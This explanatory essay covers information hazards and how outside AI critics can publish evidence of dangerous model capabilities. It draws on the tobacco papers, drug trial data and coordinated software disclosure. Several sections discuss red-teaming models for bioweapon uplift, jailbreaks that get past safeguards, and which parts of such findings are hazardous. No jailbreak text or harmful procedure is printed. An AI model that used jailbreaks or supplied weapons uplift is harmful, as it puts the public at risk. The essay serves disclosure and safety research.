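# Information hazards and what outside AI critics can publish

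## How publishing their evidence gave tobacco and drug critics power

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined the idea in *Information Hazards* (2011). It poses a particular problem for outside critics of artificial intelligence. These are the scientists, journalists and campaign groups who examine AI developers (the companies that train and release advanced models) without working for them or for a regulator. If a critic finds that a model helps people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, the obvious way to prove it is to publish the model's output, but an attacker could read that output too.

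Critics of older industries seldom had this problem. They could not recall a product, and they had far less money than the companies they opposed, but they could publish their evidence. Two American cases show how much power this gave them. In one, a professor received a box of leaked cigarette company papers. In the other, two researchers analysed a diabetes drug using trial summaries from the manufacturer's website.

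### The Brown and Williamson papers

*The Cigarette Papers* (Weiner, 1996), an article in *The Nation*, describes how internal documents leaked from Brown & Williamson, the third-largest tobacco company in the United States in the early 1990s. In 1988 one of the company's law firms hired Merrell Williams, a paralegal with a doctorate, to sort the documents for its defence against lawsuits by smokers. Williams spent more than four years reading them and came to think he was helping to conceal a fraud. The company later accused him of stealing its papers.

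On May 12, 1994, about 4,000 pages were delivered to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The return address was "Mr. Butts", a cartoon character who talks children into smoking. A month earlier, the heads of the seven biggest tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe cigarettes were addictive or caused cancer. According to the papers, people inside Brown & Williamson had known otherwise for thirty years. ABC television ran a story within a week without naming Glantz as its source. Glantz (2025) recalls in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* that he wanted time to write before the lawsuits came.

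The papers were published partly by luck, and nobody was thinking about legal strategy. Glantz's office was too small for the box and the visitors it attracted, so he gave it to the university library. The library's rules let only one person at a time read the papers, and a waiting list formed. Karen Butter, the deputy director, proposed scanning them all onto a CD-ROM, and the librarians later decided to put them on the World Wide Web as well.

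In January 1995 the company learned where the papers were, when a lawyer suing it in Mississippi tried to use them in court. In February its lawyers came to the library and demanded the papers back, an end to public access and a list of everyone who had read them. The library refused all three. The company sued and sent investigators to watch the reading room. Under that pressure, the university agreed to lock the papers in the campus police office until a court ruled.

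The company's case was weak because the library held only copies. Nothing was missing from the company's files, so it was really trying to stop the information from spreading. Because the library was already preparing to publish, the company had to ask for a prior restraint, a court order that forbids publication in advance. American courts have been very reluctant to grant those since the Pentagon Papers case, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A San Francisco court ruled that the public should have access, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *litigation documents*, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal on June 29, 1995. The first scans were online within a day, and 8,000 pages were online after six weeks.

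Glantz and his colleagues then explained what the pages meant in five articles, which the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) printed on July 19. Eight reviewers had read them, instead of the usual three. The lead article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), concluded that Brown & Williamson and the related British American Tobacco had recognised more than thirty years earlier that nicotine is addictive and that smoke is "biologically active", which in practice meant carcinogenic. It also documented lawyers steering company scientists away from certain research. This suggests that the companies did not truly doubt the link between smoking and disease, since they would then have had no reason to fear new studies of it. A companion article, *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), traced what employees wrote about nicotine between 1962 and 1984.

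The American Medical Association's trustees unanimously endorsed publication and signed an editorial urging researchers to refuse tobacco money. The association had declined to endorse the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. But more than two dozen publishers turned down Glantz's book on the papers before the University of California Press accepted it. A week after the JAMA issue, a House committee moved to cancel Glantz's cancer research grant.

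The collection kept growing, mostly through the courts. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies required them to put millions of internal documents in two public depositories. A national settlement with 46 other states made the big American firms post theirs online, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library says it began its permanent archive in 2002 with 40 million of those pages. By January 29, 2026, the archive held 145 million pages in 27 million documents (Glantz 2026, *DOJ should have been able to easily release properly redacted Epstein files*). Most come from tobacco companies, and the rest come from the opioid, chemical, drug, food and fossil fuel industries. In August 2026 the library added 694 records from a chain of gun shops.

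### Rosiglitazone and the trial register

The drug case began in June 2004, when Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued the British company GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant Paxil. He alleged that the company had withheld trials in which Paxil worked no better than a placebo in children and teenagers, and that in some of these trials it was more likely to cause suicidal thoughts. The lawsuit cited a 1998 company memo about the need to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data". In August the company settled, agreeing to pay $2.5 million and to post summaries of its results online for every trial after December 27, 2000, and for older trials it judged medically significant. The company started with 65 trials of its diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone), according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. Dyer (2004),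 in *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*, called the register the first comprehensive one in the industry.

Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic used the company's trial register, which came out of the Paxil settlement, to study the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. The early trials were too small to show its effect on the heart, although heart and circulatory disease causes most deaths among people with diabetes. Their meta-analysis, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (2007), pooled the results of 42 trials, selected from 116 they had screened. They had first identified 35 of the 42 in the register, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal, so they would have had little to pool without the settlement.

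They reported an odds ratio for heart attack of 1.43, meaning that the odds were 43% higher for patients on rosiglitazone than for patients on a placebo or another treatment. The odds are the number of patients who had a heart attack divided by the number who did not. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.03 to 1.98. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result was only just statistically significant. For death from cardiovascular causes, the ratio was 1.64, but the interval of 0.98 to 2.74 included 1, so that result was not statistically significant.

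Adding up patients from different trials is misleading, which is why the raw totals seem to contradict the finding. They show 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 others (0.59%), a slightly lower rate for the drug group. One large trial put twice as many people on the comparison drugs as on rosiglitazone, while the smaller and shorter trials together put more on rosiglitazone. Patients in a long trial have more time to have a heart attack, whatever they take. Nissen and Wolski therefore used the Peto method, which compares patients only with others in the same trial. For each trial, it takes the number of heart attacks in the drug group and subtracts the number expected if the drug made no difference. If a third of a trial's patients took rosiglitazone, for example, one would expect a third of its heart attacks among them. The method then adds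 up the differences across all the trials, allowing for how much each could vary by chance.

Regulators moved fast. In May 2007 the FDA advised patients to talk to their doctors, and NEJM Clinician noted that this advice rested largely on the meta-analysis. On June 6 the agency's head told a congressional hearing that it would strengthen the warnings on the label. In July its outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk to the heart, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. They also voted 22 to 1 to leave it on the market. Later that year the label gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind a US drug label can carry. In September 2010 European regulators suspended sales and the FDA severely restricted the drug.

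By then other researchers had been challenging the result for three years. Much of the argument concerned trials in which nobody had a heart attack, which Nissen and Wolski left out. Such a trial adds nothing to a Peto estimate, because its observed and expected events are both zero. *Rosiglitazone and Myocardial Infarction in Patients Previously Prescribed Metformin* reports that at least one study found that leaving these trials out could have overstated the danger. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* describes how researchers applied different statistical corrections to the same data and found that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant, although every version of the analysis still pointed towards harm.

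At the request of European regulators, the company ran a large trial, RECORD, which followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years and found no overall increase in cardiovascular death or hospitalisation. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the trial's result for heart attacks alone as 1.14 times the risk in the comparison group, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.63. That range includes both no effect and Nissen and Wolski's estimate of 1.43. The FDA had independent experts at Duke University re-examine the RECORD data, and they confirmed the original findings. In 2013 the agency lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. The best reading today is that Nissen and Wolski had good reason to raise the alarm and that the size of the risk, if there is one, remains unknown.

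### Public Citizen and the drug regulator

Nissen and Wolski were academics who intervened once, while the Health Research Group made the same method its permanent work. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and Sidney Wolfe, a physician, founded the group in 1971 as part of the campaign organisation Public Citizen, and Wolfe led it until 2013. Its staff searched trial data and the FDA's own files, and used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to get what was not public. They then petitioned the agency, setting out the evidence so that reporters and doctors could read it. In 1977 they petitioned against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, and the US health secretary suspended it that year. From 1988 their book *Worst Pills, Best Pills* gave the evidence directly to patients. In 2008 they petitioned the FDA to ban rosiglitazone. Public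 Citizen also had a link to the tobacco papers through a lawyer in its litigation group who became co-counsel for Merrell Williams, according to the Online Archive of California.

### What publication did for them

Publication let the public judge the evidence for itself. Smokers did not have to trust Stanton Glantz, a known opponent of the industry, because they could read the company's own memos online. In the first five weeks, readers requested more than 52,000 documents from the website, at a time when few households were online. Jurors and legislators could compare what executives had sworn in April 1994 with what their employees had written decades before. If a professor had published only a summary of the papers, the company could have denied it as one more accusation.

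Publishing the evidence also let opponents check it, which helped the critics more than one might expect. When Brown & Williamson's lawyers inspected the box of papers and demanded it back, they removed any doubt that the papers were genuine. The company also released about 4,000 more pages to counter the leak, but these filled gaps in the first set and made the story more damaging to the company, as Glantz (2021) describes in *Tobacco documents*. With rosiglitazone, the checking went partly against the critics. The manufacturer and independent statisticians had access to the same trial summaries, so they could reanalyze them and show how much the result depended on the method. This made Nissen and Wolski's conclusion less certain. But because both sides could see the data they were arguing about, the regulator had better evidence than competing assurances.

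Later critics could build on the published record, often in ways nobody had planned. In June 2026 Laura Schmidt, a professor at UCSF, published a study of how Philip Morris designed Lunchables, its packed lunches for children, using documents made public through lawsuits. Colliver (2026) reports in *How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods* that product developers struggling with the taste of a low-fat version turned to the company's experts on nicotine and flavour, and ran brain-wave tests on consumers. Researchers also still use the rosiglitazone trials. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, a statistics paper from 2026, uses an enlarged set of them to test methods for rare events. UCSF (2026) counts more than 1,200 publications that draw on its industry documents, and credits the documents with helping to bring about the law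 that lets the FDA regulate tobacco and the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. UCSF is not a neutral judge of its own archive, and the treaty had many causes. Still, it is hard to imagine the litigation of the late 1990s going the same way without the documents.

### Why it was safe, and what they still could not print

Nobody could use the published evidence to hurt others, whether it was a 1963 memo saying that nicotine is addictive or a table of heart attacks in a drug trial. If anything, the information protected its readers, who could stop smoking or ask their doctor about another drug. A frightened patient might have given up a needed medicine without medical advice, but the remedy for that was better advice, and the FDA gave some. Secrecy mainly protected the companies from lawsuits and lost sales.

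Critics faced limits on what they could publish. Patients have a right to privacy, and the archivists at UCSF remove personal details such as Social Security numbers before they post a document. Companies also claimed results as trade secrets. The Health Research Group fought one such claim over safety data on artificial lenses for the eye, and in 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that a trade secret has to concern how a company makes its product, so the results of a clinical study don't qualify. Companies could still argue that the data were confidential for other commercial reasons. Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results* reports that the Paxil settlement let GlaxoSmithKline delay posting a trial if it had a confidentiality agreement with a partner. From September 1993 until November 1995, a Kentucky court order barred Merrell Williams from discussing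 the tobacco papers even with his own lawyer, though the papers were online by the time the order ended. Brown & Williamson had sent its most damaging research to its legal department so that it could claim attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's dealings with a lawyer out of court.

Some of these limits kept evidence from the critics. GlaxoSmithKline held the records of individual patients, while Nissen and Wolski had only summaries. They could not see when each heart attack happened or whether the same patient later died, and they said this weakened their analysis. But a court could lift a seal, and a company could release its data. Privacy was easier to handle, because an archivist can black out a patient's name and leave the heart attack in the table without weakening the argument.

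### When the evidence is itself the hazard

That kind of editing often fails for dangerous findings about AI, because the details one would black out are the ones that prove the point. Two more terms help explain why. An attention hazard is the risk that publicity points attackers to an option they would have overlooked, even if it reveals no new facts. A headline announcing that a popular model is good at planning a certain type of attack contains no instructions, but it may still give someone a starting point. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a baseline such as internet search alone, and critics usually have to demonstrate it. A model that repeats what is already in a library book may sound alarming but give no uplift, so an alarming answer alone is weak evidence.

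An outside critic who claims that a model gives dangerous uplift has to convince people who have good reasons to doubt it. They will want to know which tasks the testers set, what the model answered, how the answers were checked and how the testers got past the model's safeguards. Glantz could publish the equivalent of all this, but the AI critic may have to withhold much of it, depending on the kind of detail. Publishing everything may help somebody carry out the attack the critic is warning about. But if the critic publishes only a conclusion, the public has to take it on trust, the developer can easily deny it, and the next researcher has no evidence to build on.

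## Which parts of an AI finding are dangerous to publish

Suppose an outside critic recruits forty people with no training in biology and gives them planning problems that someone preparing a biological attack would have to solve. Half of them may use a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, and the chatbot group scores three times as high. The critic now has seven kinds of information: the bare fact that the chatbot can help, the name of the model, the scores, the problems, the threat model (an account of who might attack, by what route, and where the chatbot would help), the inputs that got past the model's safeguards, and the chatbot's answers. Some of these would greatly help an attacker, but others would be useless to one, and a critic who withheld those would lose credibility without protecting anyone.

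### How true information does harm

Bostrom sorts information hazards by the form the information takes. The most obvious is the data hazard, which comes from something specific, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details from it, and sometimes just from knowing that the thing is possible.

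Attention hazards arise because an attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm, and even a warning can draw attention to one of them. Bakerlee and Alexanian's *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* cites a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept "expressing concerns that they can be produced simply".

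Bostrom's other three forms concern manner more than content. An evocation hazard arises when a vivid description stirs a reader whom a dry one would not. One of the eleven biosecurity experts interviewed for *Anonymous answers*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, complains that stories of a plague built in a garage in two months are exciting, while the truth (years of expensive work and a good chance of getting caught) would put most people off. A template hazard comes from a pattern that others can copy, as people copy a role model. A complete log of a skilled tester's work with a chatbot over several hours might be one, even with every dangerous fact blacked out. A signaling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the person making it. Bostrom's example is the able researcher who avoids a subject because it attracts cranks. A critic who announces a catastrophe but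 declines to show the evidence runs a similar risk of looking like a crank.

### The seven parts

The fact that a model has a dangerous capability is an idea hazard and an attention hazard, but usually a small one. Bakerlee and Alexanian say it seems safe to discuss what chatbots can tell people about long-established biological weapons, though they are warier of discussing whether models can invent new ones. Another expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours is stricter, noting that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. That comparison is weak for AI because developers have already said publicly that their models might be dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, records that in 2025 several developers announced extra safeguards on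 new models, saying they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Reporting the same of one more model tells an attacker little, and a critic who left it out would have no finding to publish.

Naming the model helps an attacker choose a tool, and it helps most when one model is much less guarded than its rivals. The main published advice comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The Forum is a consortium of AI developers, so its members have a commercial interest in how much evaluators reveal. It recommends naming the models tested in most cases, and accepts that naming one already on the market gives outside security experts a chance to help. But it also advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. The two recommendations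 conflict when a product on sale gets a bad result, which is the case an outside critic cares about. If the critic withholds the name, readers don't know which company to pressure, and other researchers can't repeat the test. Publishing the name is safest after the developer has fixed the weakness, but a critic who waits for a fix needs some way to make the developer hurry.

Scores are nearly harmless to publish, because nobody can build anything from a percentage. The exception is a detailed breakdown by step, which might show an attacker where the chatbot is reliable and where they would need other help. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and listed what a report on a chemical or biological test should contain. Much of it is as safe to publish as a score: the number of questions, who graded the answers and how often the graders agreed, how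 far results varied between runs, how well people did on the same questions, and what result would have counted against the conclusion. Critics can rarely cite safety as a reason to omit these details.

Test questions vary in how dangerous they are to publish. A general description such as "troubleshooting a laboratory procedure" reveals nothing hazardous, but a full set of realistic questions can show an attacker which tasks to work through. If a report omits every question, however, readers can't tell whether the test measured an important skill or introductory textbook knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum suggests printing one example with the hazardous words removed, such as the name of a virus. This is a reasonable compromise if the example is typical, though readers have to take that on trust.

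A detailed threat model is the purest kind of idea hazard because it explains which route to take and where the difficulties lie. The Forum would share one only among trusted contacts, and would keep the most severe ones mostly private even from them. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly favored sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Withholding the threat model is a serious loss for readers, who need it to connect a score to a harm. Without it, they can't tell whether a chatbot that does well on biology problems is dangerous or may simply be a good laboratory assistant. The critic can make up for some of this loss by describing the kind of attacker and the general stage of the work, such as planning or production, without giving the route.

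Inputs are a data hazard whenever they include a jailbreak, an input that makes a model answer requests its safeguards should refuse. Anyone can copy a jailbreak and use it without skill. Other methods of getting the most out of a model raise the same worry. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The Forum's experts disagreed about that, and many wanted such methods published. Readers mostly need to know how hard the safeguard was to break, because one that held out against specialists for a month may be doing its job, while one that an amateur broke in ten minutes is a serious failure. The critic can publish the hours spent and how experienced the testers were without publishing the input, which only the developer needs in order to fix the flaw.

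The model's answers are the most dangerous part of the finding and also its most direct proof. Withholding them deprives the public of less than one might expect, because a journalist who reads two pages of virology cannot tell a correct procedure from confident nonsense. The journalist would have to ask a virologist anyway, and the virologist can read the pages in private. Readers learn more from an expert's grade and an explanation of how the expert reached it than from the pages.

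### Who would use the detail

A detail's danger depends on who is likely to read it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares how much a piece of information would help well-intentioned people with how much it would help ill-intentioned ones, and recommends releasing it in whatever way most favours the well-intentioned.

Lewis and colleagues start from what is already widely available, and count a detail as highly hazardous only if it adds a significant ability to do harm. Many attacks need several pieces of knowledge. One piece is less dangerous while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous. That piece may be the practical skill of making a technique work, which scientists seldom write down. A detail is also more dangerous if it makes up for something the attacker lacks, such as money or training, and it may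 become more dangerous as equipment gets cheaper. Where nobody knows how dangerous a detail is, Lewis and colleagues lean towards caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. But they add that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, and a careful test of a chatbot provides such information.

They also distinguish between a few skilled attackers and many unskilled ones. A state weapons programme probably knows the easy facts already or will soon find them, so publishing those facts helps defenders and adds little risk. If the worry is many amateurs, even an easy fact can be risky to publish, because many of them would never have got past that step without help. Much of the concern about chatbots involves amateurs, so a critic cannot dismiss a detail as harmless just because any competent biologist knows it.

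Some people who misuse information mean no harm. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish distinguish careless readers from malicious ones, and recall that New Zealand's government refused permission to control rabbits with an imported disease. The disease began to spread there anyway in 1997, and the authorities believe farmers had smuggled it in. The AI equivalent would be a hobbyist who reads about a jailbreak, tries it out of curiosity and posts the results.

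Withholding information can also do harm. In 2013 a research group reported a new type of bacterial toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. With a journal's agreement, the group kept the genetic sequence out of public databases until somebody had a treatment, which also kept it from most of the laboratories that could have developed one. When other scientists examined the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, so the secrecy had delayed the correction of a mistake. The expert who complained to 80,000 Hours about stories of plagues built in garages describes a similar problem at companies that make DNA to order. Their staff must decide which orders look dangerous, but the government will not give them its full list of dangerous sequences.

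In 2001 Australian researchers published an experiment in which a modified mouse virus killed vaccinated mice, and readers worried that the same change might defeat a human vaccine. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on new drugs. Lewis and colleagues, who do not conclude that openness is always best, note that the virus work could at worst have threatened civilisation, whereas the toxin would at most have been a new weapon of terror, so publishing the virus work needed a stronger justification.

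### Weighing harm against defence

These considerations can be combined by comparing the harm that publication adds with the harm it prevents. Let *h* be the expected yearly harm once every would-be attacker knows the detail, *t* the number of years before it would become widely known anyway, and *k* the share of the harm that would come from attackers who already know it. Publishing now adds roughly *h* × *t* × (1 − *k*). Let *d* be the harm that publication prevents by leading to repairs, new rules or better defences. Publication is worthwhile if *d* is larger. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) name two of the same factors when they ask whether published AI research helps attackers or defenders more: whether an adequate defence is possible, and whether others would discover the knowledge independently.

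The critic should count in *d* only what publication achieves beyond a private warning. Publishing the jailbreak text gains nothing if the developer will fix the flaw after a confidential email, but *d* goes up if the developer ignores the email.

Bakerlee and Alexanian suppose that one design for a new biological weapon accounts for 5% of the total risk of a biological catastrophe over the next thirty years, and that somebody will rediscover it in exactly ten years, after which everyone will discuss it. If nobody publishes the design before then, the world is exposed to it for twenty years. If somebody publishes it today, the exposure lasts thirty years, which is 50% longer. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to exposure, the design's contribution rises from 5% to 7.5% of the original total, so the total risk rises by 2.5%.

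Bakerlee and Alexanian mistakenly describe this as an increase of 2.5 percentage points in the thirty-year risk. Their figure would be right if the design had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but they define its contribution as 5% of the total risk. If the total risk is 10%, the design contributes 0.5 percentage points, and early publication adds another 0.25, bringing the total to 10.25%. That increase is a tenth of the one they state, though it is still large when the outcome is a global catastrophe.

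Early release raises the risk from the design from 0.50 to 0.75 points, so the resulting defences would have to remove a third of that risk across the whole thirty years to bring it back to 0.50. If rediscovery were only one year away, removing a thirtieth would be enough. The decision to publish can therefore depend on how soon others will find the same thing, which a critic can usually only guess. The risk may also grow unevenly over time, and the case for publishing would be stronger if a good defence blocked other weapons too.

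People who want to publish often say that somebody less responsible will soon do it anyway. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that "soon" can be a long time. Darwin had the idea of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace did, and when Thomas Huxley heard it, he thought himself stupid for having missed it. The less responsible person can also still publish after someone else has, and two accounts of a weapon may be worse than one. This reply is strong for a new threat model but weaker for a jailbreak of a popular chatbot, which huge numbers of people can test every day.

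### Software can be patched, bodies cannot

Computer security specialists publish flaws in great detail, usually after giving the manufacturer a few weeks or months to fix them. The manufacturer can send out a patch, other programmers learn to avoid the same error, and users can protect themselves fairly cheaply. Publishing has also taught companies to fix flaws promptly. In biology there is no manufacturer to notify. A vaccine or drug against one particular threat can take years, a general remedy may not exist, and protecting whole populations in the meantime is enormously expensive. In the comparison above, *d* is therefore often large for software and small for biology.

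Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people debating openness in AI have borrowed their conclusions from computer security, where disclosure often favours the defender, and that nobody can assume the same for AI research. Findings about dangerous chatbots show why, because a single finding can include both a jailbreak and the answer the chatbot gave. The jailbreak is a software problem that the developer can fix by retraining the model or adding a filter, after which the jailbreak's text is mostly of historical interest. But if the answer contains a correct step towards a biological weapon, that step remains correct after the fix, and anyone who saved the published answer still has it.

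When a chatbot finds a vulnerability in software, its answer becomes safer to publish over time because the software's owner can fix the vulnerability. Critics who study hacking can therefore expect to eventually publish more than critics who study biology. The hard case for both groups is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove many of the safeguards. Waiting to publish until the model is fixed makes little sense if the fix can't reach the people who might misuse the model. But a warning may still persuade a developer not to release the next model in the same way.

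### "It is already online"

Bengio and colleagues argue that a chatbot can help an attacker even when the information is already on the internet. It lets a novice find the information faster and see how it applies to the task at hand, and it can supply some of the practical know-how that people normally pick up in a laboratory. Their argument responds to a common objection to caution, which is that chatbots learned what they know from public text, so an attacker could look it up. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, a difference that access to the facts would not explain.

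Those were problems on a computer screen, and some experts still think that a lack of equipment, materials and hands-on skill would stop most novices. Even so, the result undermines the objection. Choosing the right facts out of thousands, putting them in order and explaining them takes work, and anyone who does that work for an attacker has helped. A critic whose report prints a chatbot's well-organised answer gives the same help to people who could not have got past the safeguards themselves.

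The objection is stronger when it concerns a single well-known fact. Another expert in the 80,000 Hours interviews argues that an adversary clever enough to exploit new biotechnology is clever enough to read the journals, and that a less capable one could do little with the idea. Crawford and colleagues complain that people shut down conversations about biological risk by crying "info hazard" even when the information is already available, which drives away the people looking for solutions. Heavy-handed secrecy can also draw attention to an idea because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. A critic therefore gains nothing by redacting what is in every textbook, and may do harm.

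### What the law forbids

The critic in the opening example should have called a lawyer long before deciding what to publish. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who study how AI assists weapons development, or who publish the results, may unintentionally violate national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The legal risk is greatest for uplift studies in which people carry out real procedures. Good intentions may not be a defence. A small campaign group is also less likely than a large company to have specialist lawyers.

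Researchers often use harmless proxy tasks, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria, that require skills similar to those needed for a dangerous task. This solves much of the publication problem, because the critic can print the whole procedure. But the critic also has to persuade readers that someone who does better at the harmless task would also do better at the dangerous one, and the evidence for that may itself be hazardous or secret. Governments classify much of the relevant information, especially about how other states use AI.

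Outsiders have few safe places to take what they find. An expert who works in government told 80,000 Hours that people on American government contracts may have to keep a weakness they discover secret from the moment they think of it. These contractors have rules to follow and officials to tell, which academics with a dangerous result often lack. Legal liability adds to the problem, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists protection from it among the things needed to stop people from withholding information that others could use.

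### Five careful critics

Several critics may test the same chatbot and find the same thing, and then the least cautious of them decides for everyone whether to publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this happens even if all of them are careful and want only the common good.

If five critics each hold a detail that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one makes a dangerous detail public. In general, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each person's chance of error and *N* is the number of people. It rises to 65% with ten critics and 88% with twenty.

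Real critics are not fully independent. They read the same papers and talk to the same experts, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and the true figure for five of them probably lies between 10% and 41%. The formula also leaves out the danger that each critic may publish a different piece that is safe by itself. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works, a secret that only four governments were thought to hold, and printed it to protest nuclear secrecy.

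The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block publication. If five reviewers each have a veto, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe detail dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the same problem. A critic who seeks everyone's permission, including the developer's, replaces a bias toward publishing with a bias toward withholding.

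*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay attacking the idea, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. The tobacco papers support the essay's case. Merrell Williams took them without anyone's consent, and a committee of sensible people might well have told him not to, but the worst that could have followed was a lawsuit and some embarrassment. The curse matters most when the harm is large and irreversible, which is true of only a few AI findings.

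A critic working alone can correct for the curse by asking, "If I turned out to be the only one who thought this was safe, would I still think so?" A group decision works better. If the five critics in the example vote and follow the majority, a bad release requires at least three of them to be wrong at once, and the chance of one falls from 41% to under 1%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, sums up the rule as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that members who lose the vote follow the result but need not change their minds.

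*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has the lead researcher convene a committee for every decision to withhold something. The committee includes a safety reviewer who had no part in the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. The researchers then state publicly that they have withheld something and give the basic reason. Bostrom notes in his work on information hazards that rules restricting information have often served the people who made them, and this procedure guards against that. It adds a modest amount of bureaucracy for a university, but a journalist or a three-person campaign group would have to find reviewers among people they know and persuade them to handle material that might be illegal to hold.

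## Coordinated disclosure of software flaws and of dangerous model behaviour

People who find security flaws in software usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means first telling the party that can fix a flaw, then telling the public after a fix or a deadline. The deadline makes software companies act, and AI critics who wait for a fix need a similar way to hurry developers. AI developers ask people who find dangerous model behaviour to report it to them and stay quiet, but they have mostly not adopted the deadline.

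### From report to publication

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows a strict version of the procedure. According to the team's FAQ (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025), a researcher first sends the vendor (the company or open-source project that makes the software) a detailed technical report of the flaw, which includes a notice that the report will become public in 90 days. This starts the embargo, the period when the finder keeps the flaw secret. Until the embargo ends, only the team can read the flaw's entry in its database.

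The vendor then checks the report, writes a fix and sends it to users. Project Zero's researchers often suggest a fix themselves, and they have several times found the vendor's first attempt incomplete. If the fix comes out within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days so that people can install it, and then publishes the details. A vendor that is nearly ready and commits to a date can get up to 14 extra days. Otherwise the team publishes on day 90, even if there is no fix. If a vendor declines to fix the flaw, the team publishes it with a comment on the vendor's reasons. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days.

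Finders can also report through a coordinator, the best known of which is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards the report to every affected vendor, credits the finder unless they prefer otherwise, and publishes after 45 days. It includes the vendor's reply even when the vendor disputes the finding. If a vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC tries to warn other companies that build the faulty software into their own products, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes anyway.

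### Silence, full disclosure and the deadline

Coordinated disclosure did not exist in the early years of computer security. According to an essay for Aspen Digital by four employees of the cable company Comcast, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately on mailing lists such as BugTraq, while vendors sometimes denied that the flaws were real. Some companies tried to punish or censor the researchers. Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw without waiting for a fix. It gets the vendor's attention, but it also gives attackers the flaw while every user is still exposed. Telling only the vendor avoids that danger but leaves the vendor free to do nothing.

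CERT/CC, which has taken reports since 1988, at first did not publish flaws that vendors had left unfixed. By 2000, some well-known finders were giving companies only a few hours' notice before publishing, according to Information Security News. That October, CERT/CC (2000) announced on BugTraq that it would start publishing flaws after 45 days, with or without a patch. It continued to withhold exploits, the working code that shows how to attack a flaw, as Government Technology reported. CERT/CC defends the deadline partly as a protection for vendors. In its experience, finders who see no prospect of responsible publication feel that they have to publish everything themselves to force the vendor to act.

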